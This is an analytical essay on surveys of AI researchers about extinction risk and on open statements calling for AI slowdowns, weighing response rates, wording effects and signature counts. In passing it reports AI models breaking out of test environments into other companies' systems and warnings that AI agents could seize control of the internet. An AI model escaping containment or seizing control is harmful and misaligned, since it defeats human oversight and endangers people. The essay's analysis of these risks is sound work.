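In the newest survey of AI researchers, more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable models. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported this on 7 November and took it as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. Even an unrepresentative sample can show this if it includes a fair number of uneasy researchers who aren't campaigners. It is harder to tell whether most researchers want a slowdown, because the survey's result depends on who received it, who answered it and what other options they had.

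Earlier surveys suggest that opinion has moved. In October 2023, respondents to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were split fairly evenly between wanting faster and slower progress. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in a University College London (UCL) survey in summer 2024, about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. Anyone who wants a slowdown should also oppose developing AI as quickly as possible, so at most about four in ten of the UCL respondents can have wanted one. A majority in 2026 would be a real change if the samples were comparable. But the questions differ, and someone could want to stop the most powerful models while welcoming faster progress in medical AI. Researchers may also want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks, without expecting extinction.

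In another recent study, researchers from Queensland and MIT questioned 272 specialists in AI risk from industry, academia, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), published in June. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see how the others responded. The experts put catastrophic risks from AI far above the levels normally considered tolerable, MIT Sloan reports. Even with some safeguards, they gave the worst risks a chance of more than 10%, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

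Those answers can't show what AI researchers in general think, because the organisers looked for people who work on AI risk. The risks also include hacking and AI-designed bioweapons, so a 10% chance of one of these catastrophes is a much weaker claim than a 10% chance of extinction.

On extinction itself, people still mostly quote the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. She was replying to AlexChalk's forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

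### The 2023 AI Impacts survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the 2023 round. They wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted, or 2,778 people, responded between 5 and 24 October 2023. The 2022 round covered only two of the six venues and had 738 respondents.

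Grace and colleagues gave most questions to a random subset of respondents, which kept the survey short and let them test whether small changes in wording altered the answers. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Some readers saw a few hundred answers to a question and wrongly assumed that everyone else had skipped it.

Nearly all respondents answered two questions that mentioned extinction. For the first, they assumed that high-level machine intelligence exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, each person received one of three versions, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

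| What respondents estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% |

Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the question.

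The medians in the table can't all be right. The median for extinction from losing control of AI is higher than the median for extinction from AI by any cause, which includes losing control. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The likely explanation is that people favour round numbers. If most answers near the middle are either 5% or 10%, the median jumps from one to the other when a few respondents in a hundred change their answer. The difference between a 5% and a 10% median is therefore less important than it looks.

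The mean estimate for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years was 14.4%, much higher than the median of 5%. Since at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 23.8%. People can quote the mean or the median depending on how frightening a figure they want, but neither describes a typical worried researcher or a typical calm one.

Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of being feasible, and the other half how likely it was to be feasible by a given year. The first group expected a 50% chance within 17 years and the second within 34. The combined forecasts also still showed the gap between tasks and occupations that Yudkowsky noticed in the 2016 round. They gave a 50% chance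 of automating all tasks by 2047, but all occupations only by 2116, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap.

The extinction medians look stable by comparison, but all four questions asked for a percentage. Their agreement therefore doesn't rule out the far larger effect seen in the experiment that used answers in the form "1 in X".

About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. "Most AI researchers in the survey were optimistic" and "about half saw a serious chance of disaster" are both accurate summaries, and many respondents fit both.

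### The UCL survey and the 3% figure

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked AI researchers what worries them, but did not ask for predictions. They invited 99,516 people, randomly selected from authors who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. It has three possible response rates, depending on who counts as a respondent.

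| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report the highest figure, 7.6%. Grace uses the lowest, rounded to 4%, when she compares their survey with her own 15%. Her comparison is a little unfair, because she doesn't remove anyone from her own total. But about 95% of the people who started her survey finished it, so its completion rate is roughly 14%, still more than twice UCL's 5.3%.

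The best-known UCL result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues read 3,718 answers and assigned each to up to three of 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common, appearing in 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Alignment and control appeared in 4.0%, and existential risk in 3.4%, or about 126 answers.

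These percentages depend on how the researchers defined their categories. With 51 of them, almost any single worry will look rare. Advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately from existential risk and alignment. Combined, these concerns come to as much as 12%, which would put them ahead of malicious use. But one could just as well merge malicious use with misuse, which would put it back in front.

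A median estimate of 5% for extinction is compatible with 3% of researchers naming it as their greatest worry, because judging how likely a risk is differs from ranking it against other risks. Suppose every researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 60% chance of causing mass unemployment. They might all name unemployment as their greatest worry, in which case the median estimate for extinction would be 5% even though nobody named it. Now suppose that 3% of researchers fear extinction most and all the others consider it impossible. The median would be zero, even though 3% named it. The UCL figure is therefore very weak evidence of the probability a typical researcher would give.

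In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, a large majority of respondents agreed that they worry about AI harming some members of the public more than others, but only 3.8% named inequality as their biggest worry. That low figure doesn't mean that AI researchers don't care about inequality.

The two surveys are still in some tension. The more worried half of the AI Impacts respondents gave extinction or disempowerment within a century an average probability of nearly 24%. Someone who believed this would probably name it as their greatest worry, but at most 12% of the UCL respondents named anything similar. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap, since UCL's included scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to answer the AI Impacts survey. Or people may write down "20%" without being nearly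 as afraid as a one-in-five chance of catastrophe would justify. This last possibility would give skeptics a better argument than the 3% figure alone.

The two surveys had roughly similar results on the overall balance of AI's benefits and risks. In the UCL survey, 87% of respondents thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater.

### The people who didn't answer

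About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey didn't take part. If their opinions differ from those of the researchers who did, the results have non-response bias.

The lowest of the published shares is the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Because 15% of the people contacted responded, the true share among everyone contacted could, without further evidence, be anywhere from 5.7% (38% of 15%), if no non-respondents would have given such a high answer, to 90.7%, if all of them would have.

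Neither extreme is realistic, but even the lower one represents about 1,000 published AI researchers. The claim that hardly anyone in the field takes the risk seriously is therefore false, whatever the non-respondents believe.

A more realistic range can be estimated by assuming that worried researchers, meaning those who would give a probability of at least 10%, are more likely to answer than the others. Among respondents, the odds of being worried are 38 to 62. If worried researchers are three times as likely to answer, the true odds are a third of that, and the true share is about 17%.

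| Worried researchers answer | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| One-third as often as others | 65% |
| Equally often | 38% |
| Twice as often | 23% |
| Three times as often | 17% |

In the last case, about 34% of worried researchers and 11% of the others answered the survey. The true share of worried researchers would be below 10% only if they answered more than five times as often as the others.

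Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that the bias is probably small. She and her colleagues wrote to each researcher individually, offered payment, sent reminders and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and extinction didn't come up until the third page. If the subject put off unconcerned researchers, many should have quit when they reached it, but hardly anyone did. In the 2016 round, a slightly larger share of the researchers contacted took part, and their median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5%.

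Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with the subject having come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. People are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of a danger they have barely considered.

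This evidence is weaker support for deferring to the respondents as experts, because the people least likely to have taken part out of worry also know the least about the question. Their 5% figure helps to show that the sample isn't full of activists, but it is close to a first impression.

AI safety specialists were probably more likely to take part, as Grace concedes. But only 10.3% of respondents said that the impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them gave at least 10%, excluding them would lower the share of respondents who did so from 38% to 31%, a noticeable drop but far too small to make the worry disappear.

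Some researchers also decline to take part because of their opinions. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which they made up about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this is too high. If all of them would have answered below 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who took part, the true share answering 10% or higher would be 35%.

Other response biases had different effects. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so a sample that included them in proportion to their numbers would show slightly higher probabilities of extinction overall.

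None of this rules out a bias towards people who enjoy speculating about the future, since the invitation said that the survey was about the future. A researcher who thinks such forecasts are worthless has little reason to reply and may also be less worried than average. Grace can't detect this bias by looking at dropouts or demographics.

A small follow-up study could greatly narrow the possible range, now 5.7% to 90.7%, for the share of contacted researchers who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. AI Impacts could pick 400 non-respondents at random, pay them well and ask them only the extinction question. Suppose 320 replied and 30% of them gave at least 10%. Whatever the other 80 believed, the share among everyone contacted would then lie between about 26% and 43%, give or take some sampling error. This would cost much less than another survey of thousands.

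Critics also object to the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

He is right about the question with five outcomes. A researcher who answers 5% on the assumption that such machines will exist, but thinks there is only an even chance of that, is giving them a 2.5% chance of leading to disaster. A newspaper that omits the assumption doubles the estimate. But the three other questions don't include it, and their medians are just as high. Tim van Erven's complaint that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen is harder to answer, because it applies to all four questions. If respondents had first had to describe how extinction could happen,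 some might have lowered their estimate because they couldn't think of a way, and others might have raised it because they thought of several.

### How people quote the surveys

Sundin complained in 2023 that some people who warn of AI catastrophe report "half of respondents" as "half of AI researchers". The figure came from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which ran from June to August. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 738 replied, some only in part. Of those who answered the question about long-run outcomes, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad one. That is at most 354 people, or about 8% of those contacted.

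People who know the survey well also generalize from its respondents to all AI researchers. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* correctly attributed the 5% to a majority of respondents. It then quoted Grace as saying that "most AI researchers" don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity. Her evidence about non-response makes this a reasonable inference, but a small difference in response rates could eliminate the majority. If 55% of respondents hold this view, the true share would be only half if they were about 1.2 times as likely to respond as other researchers. Her claim is safer if researchers who give a 1% or 2% chance also count as not finding extinction strongly implausible.

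The UCL result has been exaggerated in a similar way. The headline of Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by one of the UCL researchers, gives the answer "Our survey suggests not". But respondents could name only their single greatest worry. The same reasoning would imply that AI researchers aren't concerned about bias, which 4.5% named, or about damage to the environment, which 1.3% named.

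Both camps also criticize surveys selectively. A skeptic who rejects the AI Impacts median because 85% of researchers didn't answer must, to be consistent, also reject the UCL survey's 3%, since more than 96% of the people UCL invited didn't say what worried them most. By the same arithmetic as before, the share of everyone invited who would have named existential risk could be anything from 0.1% to 96%. O'Donovan and colleagues assume there was some self-selection.

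Grace in turn criticises the UCL survey for its low response rate, for not measuring non-response bias and for not being open about how invitees were chosen. The first two points are fair. O'Donovan and colleagues have since answered most of the third. In their 2026 paper, they list the subject areas and dates they used and explain that they picked authors at random from the resulting list.

People can be selective even in which surveys they look for. In the forum post that Grace replied to, AlexChalk asked for other recent surveys of AI researchers "with a similar result" to the 5% median. AlexChalk may have just wanted something newer to cite, but a collection of surveys chosen because they agree has the same fault as a list of experts chosen because they agree. The request would have excluded the UCL survey, which was recent and larger.

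Some people who warn of AI catastrophe can make their case without a majority of researchers agreeing with them. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that even a 5% probability of killing everyone should cause extreme alarm. If that is right, it hardly matters whether a perfect survey would find a median of 5% or 2%, since a 2% chance of extinction would also be alarming. Their argument depends much more on whether researchers can estimate such a risk than on how many of them answered the survey.

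### The AAAI survey and what has happened since

Skeptics can also cite a 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American AI society. In its survey of 475 people, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite this figure with approval, although it is a prediction about future technology, the kind of result they object to in the AI Impacts survey. They also complain that some widely reported surveys had small samples, but the AAAI sample was about a sixth the size of AI Impacts' 2023 sample.

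The same AAAI survey also has a result that the other side can cite: 77% of respondents would prioritize designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing general intelligence directly. Neither figure is strong evidence of what respondents think about extinction. A researcher could doubt that scaling is enough, expect someone to invent a better method and still fear the result. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. That is compatible with the AAAI figure on scaling, because the UCL question didn't specify how people would build it.

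Events since then have made the 76% much less reassuring. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one, is now plausible because frontier AI has become good enough at programming, mathematics, research and working coherently for long periods. AI companies are starting to pursue this process.

The AAAI respondents might still be right in a narrow sense. Companies have also changed how they train their models, so today's systems don't test scaling alone. But someone who felt safe because they expected current approaches to reach a limit now has to consider that AI built with those approaches may help find new ones to replace them.

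In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that the argument had an "even chance" of being broadly correct. But the median probability they gave to a dramatic acceleration within two years of high-level machine intelligence was only 20%. A risk proponent could quote the first result and a skeptic the second.

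Conitzer argues that there is no clear framework yet for thinking about where recursive self-improvement would lead, so its new plausibility doesn't by itself make extinction likely. But that plausibility makes the older surveys a poor guide to what researchers believe now. The 5% figure dates from October 2023 and the 3% figure from the summer of 2024, before respondents had seen AI that could do much of their own job.

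## What signatures on open statements show

A signed statement shows that the signatories put their names to its wording. Like Scott Alexander's list of worried researchers, it can refute the claim that no serious scientist holds a view, but it can't show how common the view is. People who run surveys at least know how many researchers they asked, but nobody counts the people who declined to sign a statement or never saw it.

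People also decline to sign for opposite reasons, so a missing name doesn't necessarily mean that person is skeptical of AI risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. LeCun didn't sign because he disagreed with its premise, while Yudkowsky thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

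A missing name may not mean disagreement. Euronews (2026) noted that Sam Altman did not sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of AI companies. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development.

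### Five statements about AI risk

| Statement | Signers | Request | Would it restrict AI companies at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 1,100 early on, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | Stop training AI more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Yes |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the main AI companies | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | No |
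| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | About 134,000 in the end, including Hinton and Bengio | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it | Yes |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies | US support for developing ways to slow AI | No |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | About 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio | An international body to set containment standards and record security incidents | Yes, during testing |

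The May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind it, says it wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts share them. The list of signatures does this well, but the sentence contains no probability. Someone who puts the risk at 90% could sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 0.5%, since 0.5% of eight billion lives is 40 million. The signatures therefore don't support Hinton's 10% or any other figure.

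Who signs a statement also depends on what it would require of them. Meyer (2023) observed that the May statement attracted many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Musk was the only head of an AI company to sign the pause letter, while the heads of all the major companies signed the May statement. None of these company heads had signed the superintelligence statement by October 2025. Their beliefs about the danger may have been the same each time, but only the May statement would have let their companies carry on with their work. Even the pause letter did not bind its signers, and Musk had launched his own AI company by July 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

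The superintelligence statement has by far the longest list of signers, and the least useful one for learning what experts think. It had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety described it in a newsletter, and the Future of Life Institute's website later showed about 134,000. CyberScoop named Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt among the signers. That is good evidence of wide political appeal, but Bannon's signature is not evidence of whether engineers could control superintelligence. The same is true of the signatures on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters include unions of teachers and actors.

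The statement also makes "broad scientific consensus" a condition for lifting the ban, but does not define the term. If it required agreement from most of the leading pioneers of deep learning, Hinton and Bengio could keep the ban in place over LeCun's objections. One can defend that as caution, but it means that disagreement among experts counts in favour of a ban.

### What the AI companies' employees agreed to

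*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the statement's website showed 1,171 soon afterwards. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 on 2 August. The highest figure, about 1,337, comes from *Import AI 467* by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the statement.

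The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They disagree about whether anyone should use the tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Vie McCoy signed but said "I'm not in favor of stopping", and another colleague, Dean Ball, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary.

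Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praises the letter for leaving room for signers with different beliefs. Nate Soares, whom he quotes at length, is less pleased because he suspects that the phrase "address emerging risks" makes readers think of AI systems that hack other companies, while many signers mean AI that could wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous and says that this was deliberate. The ambiguity was probably a good way to gather support, but the more beliefs a text accommodates, the less anyone can infer about what a particular signer believes. Mowshowitz therefore goes too far when he says the letter unmistakably shows that many employees are "terrified".

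This list is unusual in having a rough denominator. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz gives the results:

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All of these | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

The figures are only a lower bound on support. They were counted on the day the statement came out, when many staff may not have seen it yet, so the 96% who hadn't signed didn't necessarily refuse. The signers include a recruiter and an account executive, so the figures don't measure support among AI researchers alone. For Google, the signers seem to come from anywhere in the company, while the denominator covers only DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

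### The containment letter of October 2026

Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that scientists from 34 countries asked for independent oversight of models capable of cyberattacks, after AI models broke out of their test environments and into other companies' systems. The scientists wanted developers to keep such models off external networks at first.

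Reuters points out that LeCun, who blames such incidents on engineering failures, didn't sign. But someone who shares that view could have signed, because if bad engineering let the models out, better containment standards are the obvious remedy. Neither the 400 signatures nor LeCun's absence is much evidence about the risk of extinction.

The list also depends on who received the letter. Nearly 70 of the 400 signers, about a sixth, were Canadian, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). Canada has far less than a sixth of the world's AI and security researchers, so the drafters, who included David Lie of the University of Toronto, probably sent the letter to people they knew.

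### Statements from the other side

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied to the pause letter within days. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, to support its claim that AI as capable as people could pose profound risks. The four described the letter as fearmongering about imaginary digital minds, though they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reports that DAIR, Gebru's research institute, reissued the reply after the May statement and quotes its claim that AI's harms "are real and present".

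Four people wrote the reply, and over a thousand signed the letter. The four are a much better authority on what the 2021 paper showed, but neither number settles any question about extinction.

Other counter-statements are about who should have access to AI models. LeCun and Ng signed one that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published in October 2023. It argued that openness makes AI safer and that tight corporate control is not the only protection against large-scale harm. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a similar letter, which Willison says Microsoft organised. It warned that companies relying only on closed models create single points of failure.

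Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could sign either of these statements if they thought outside researchers would find dangerous flaws sooner. OpenAI signed the companies' letter and also endorsed the employees' request for ways to slow AI. The signatures are not votes on the same question, so subtracting one list from another doesn't show which view has more support.

### When people cite a mild text for a strong claim

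On 10 August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button", and demanded that they pause AI development immediately. The phrase is a reasonable description of tools for slowing AI, but a reader would naturally conclude that the scientists wanted a pause, and the statement contains no request that any company slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

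Sanders had better support for his demand in the same letter, where he quoted promises by all three companies to stop or delay development under certain conditions. If those conditions had been met, the promises would justify a pause whatever the employees thought.

Journalists have made similar mistakes. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented a request for tools that would make a slowdown possible as a request for the slowdown itself. Wired's headline on the pause letter, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, named a product that the proposed pause would not have shut down.

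In July 2023, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a skeptical letter with more than 1,300 signatures. It called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity, provided that people make the right decisions about how to develop and use it. Many risk proponents could agree that AI would do good on that condition, since they fear that people will make the wrong decisions. The chief executive of BCS, Rashik Parmar, said the letter showed that the UK tech community didn't believe in a nightmare of "evil robot overlords". He left out the condition, and he spoke for an industry of well over a million people when at most about one in a thousand of them had signed.

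### Why long lists mislead

The best-known example of a misleading list is the Oregon Petition, which began circulating in 1998. More than 31,000 Americans signed its claim that there was no convincing evidence of greenhouse gases causing catastrophic warming. The organisers accepted anyone with a degree in science, including doctors and engineers. More than ten million Americans qualified, so about 0.3% of those eligible signed. By the organisers' own count, only 39 signers were climatologists. Despite its length, the list is compatible with nearly every climate scientist disagreeing with the claim.

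Project Steve is a parody of such lists. After opponents of evolution published a list of scientists who doubted Darwin, the National Center for Science Education in 2003 started a list of scientists who accept evolution and are named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie. It has more than 1,400 names. About 1% of Americans have such a name, so the list represents roughly 140,000 scientists.

The joke in Project Steve works because a first name has nothing to do with a person's opinion of evolution. The organisers of AI statements usually start with people they expect to agree. To copy Project Steve properly, they would have to choose a group by some feature unrelated to views on AI risk and publish how many of its members refused to sign, which would amount to a small survey.

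### How many independent judgements a list contains

Suppose that everyone on a list does believe the same thing. Their judgements still count for less if they persuaded one another or relied on the same evidence. Statisticians have a formula for the effective number of independent judgements:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, each person counts in full, and if r is 1, together they count as one person. For 1,171 signers and an assumed r of 0.1, the result is 1,171/118, or about 10.

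The formula comes from averaging estimates. If n people make independent errors, each with variance σ², the error of their average has variance σ²/n. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation r, the errors don't cancel as well, and the variance becomes σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is how many independent people would produce an equally accurate average.

| Assumed r | 20 people | 400 people | 1,171 people |
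|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 400 | 1,171 |
| 0.01 | 17 | 80 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/r. If r is 0.1, the organisers could collect a million signatures and the effective number would still be below 10. Recruiting people who think differently from the existing signers would raise it more than recruiting people who think like them.

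The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair of people has the same correlation. Neither assumption holds for the employees' statement. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the first-day list, in which 533 of the 1,134 signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Colleagues presumably share more of their errors than strangers do. In the extreme case where each company's signers shared a single judgement and the four companies judged independently, the list would be equivalent to 2.9 independent judgements. The figure is below four because nearly half the signers worked at Anthropic.

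Nobody knows r for these signers. To measure it, researchers would need the signers' estimates on many questions with known answers, so they could check how often the signers were wrong together. Here the signers all gave the same answer to a single question. That agreement doesn't reveal r, because people agree when they copy each other and also when each reads the evidence correctly.

There are good reasons to think r is well above zero. The signers had all just heard about the attack on Hugging Face, and many see the same unpublished results at work. Even the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had less in common, nearly all underestimated AI progress. Adding up several lists doesn't solve the problem, because the same people keep reappearing. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports on a September paper by more than 20 researchers about runaway AI progress. Clark,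 OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's Dawn Song, who had all signed the employees' statement, were co-authors. Hinton and Bengio were also co-authors, and they signed the containment letter two weeks later.

The formula also doesn't account for how people got onto the list. If ten independent experts, picked at random, all agreed with a claim, their agreement would multiply its odds by about 4,800, given the invented probabilities from the 20-expert example. But the signers are on the list because they agreed. Anyone could find ten supporters among 26,000 employees, even if most of them thought the opposite.

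The employees' statement says, in part, that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This claim doesn't depend on the arithmetic above, because the signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of Anthropic, who know firsthand what their companies believe. A few such signers are enough to establish it, unless they have a reason to exaggerate.

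## Discounting experts for their interests, affiliations or conclusions

In September 2026, employees of the leading AI companies publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Much of the argument that followed was about whether they had a reason to exaggerate.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, where a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he didn't call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it was too weak to withstand the pressure to compete. He also thought that researchers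 who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that he accused Anthropic of racing because it believed itself the only responsible AI company.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half, judging by the time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Other employees joined in, though not all went as far. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but Zeteo still counted him among nine experts warning that AI could kill everyone very soon.

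Better-known researchers backed the warning. Hinton told the BBC the next day that 10% was a reasonable estimate, and Bengio wrote that month that AI already had the skills to do serious harm. Chivers reported that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. He warned that without more safeguards, a swarm of AI agents could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months (Veiga (2026), *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*).

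President Trump rejected an AI slowdown because he wanted to stay ahead of China. He also blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). His administration focused its criticism on effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes how the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and how David Sacks, a Trump adviser, attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. A week later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia suspected "ulterior reasons" behind the warnings, according to *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026).

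In an interview published by Fortune on 1 October, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents of AI systems hacking other companies and wasn't worried "at all" about human extinction. He said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. He called the movement "super toxic", said that its members in AI companies suffer from "paranoia", and described Amodei as "deluded".

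Three days later the French newspaper Libération published an interview with Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who shares LeCun's view (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Jordan calls the resignations a "moralizing performance" and superintelligence a science-fiction term.

These people gave many different reasons for believing or discounting a speaker, and most of the reasons also apply to somebody they didn't mention.

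| Reason | Who gave it, and about whom | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| They build the technology | Senator Bernie Sanders, about the employees | LeCun, who has built AI for decades |
| He gave up money to speak | Coxon, about himself | Anyone who pays a price for an opinion, alarmed or calm |
| Warnings advertise AI's power | Skeptics, about AI companies | Any company that boasts about its AI |
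| They must have ulterior reasons | Huang, about the heads of AI companies | Huang, whose company sells them chips |
| They belong to effective altruism | LeCun and the administration, about safety researchers | Any group whose members share friends and funders |
| They are paranoid or deluded | LeCun, about effective altruists and Amodei | Anyone whose conclusion the listener finds absurd |
| They are young and often not engineers | Jordan, about company employees | Neither Coxon, who trained models, nor Hinton |
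| He never built a company with real services | Jordan, about Hinton | Most academics on both sides |

### Who gains from being believed

An interest is a reason to discount a statement if it would lead the speaker to say the same thing even if it were false, so it doesn't count equally against everything the speaker says. A car dealer's praise for a car is weak evidence, but a dealer's admission that the brakes are worn is worth taking seriously.

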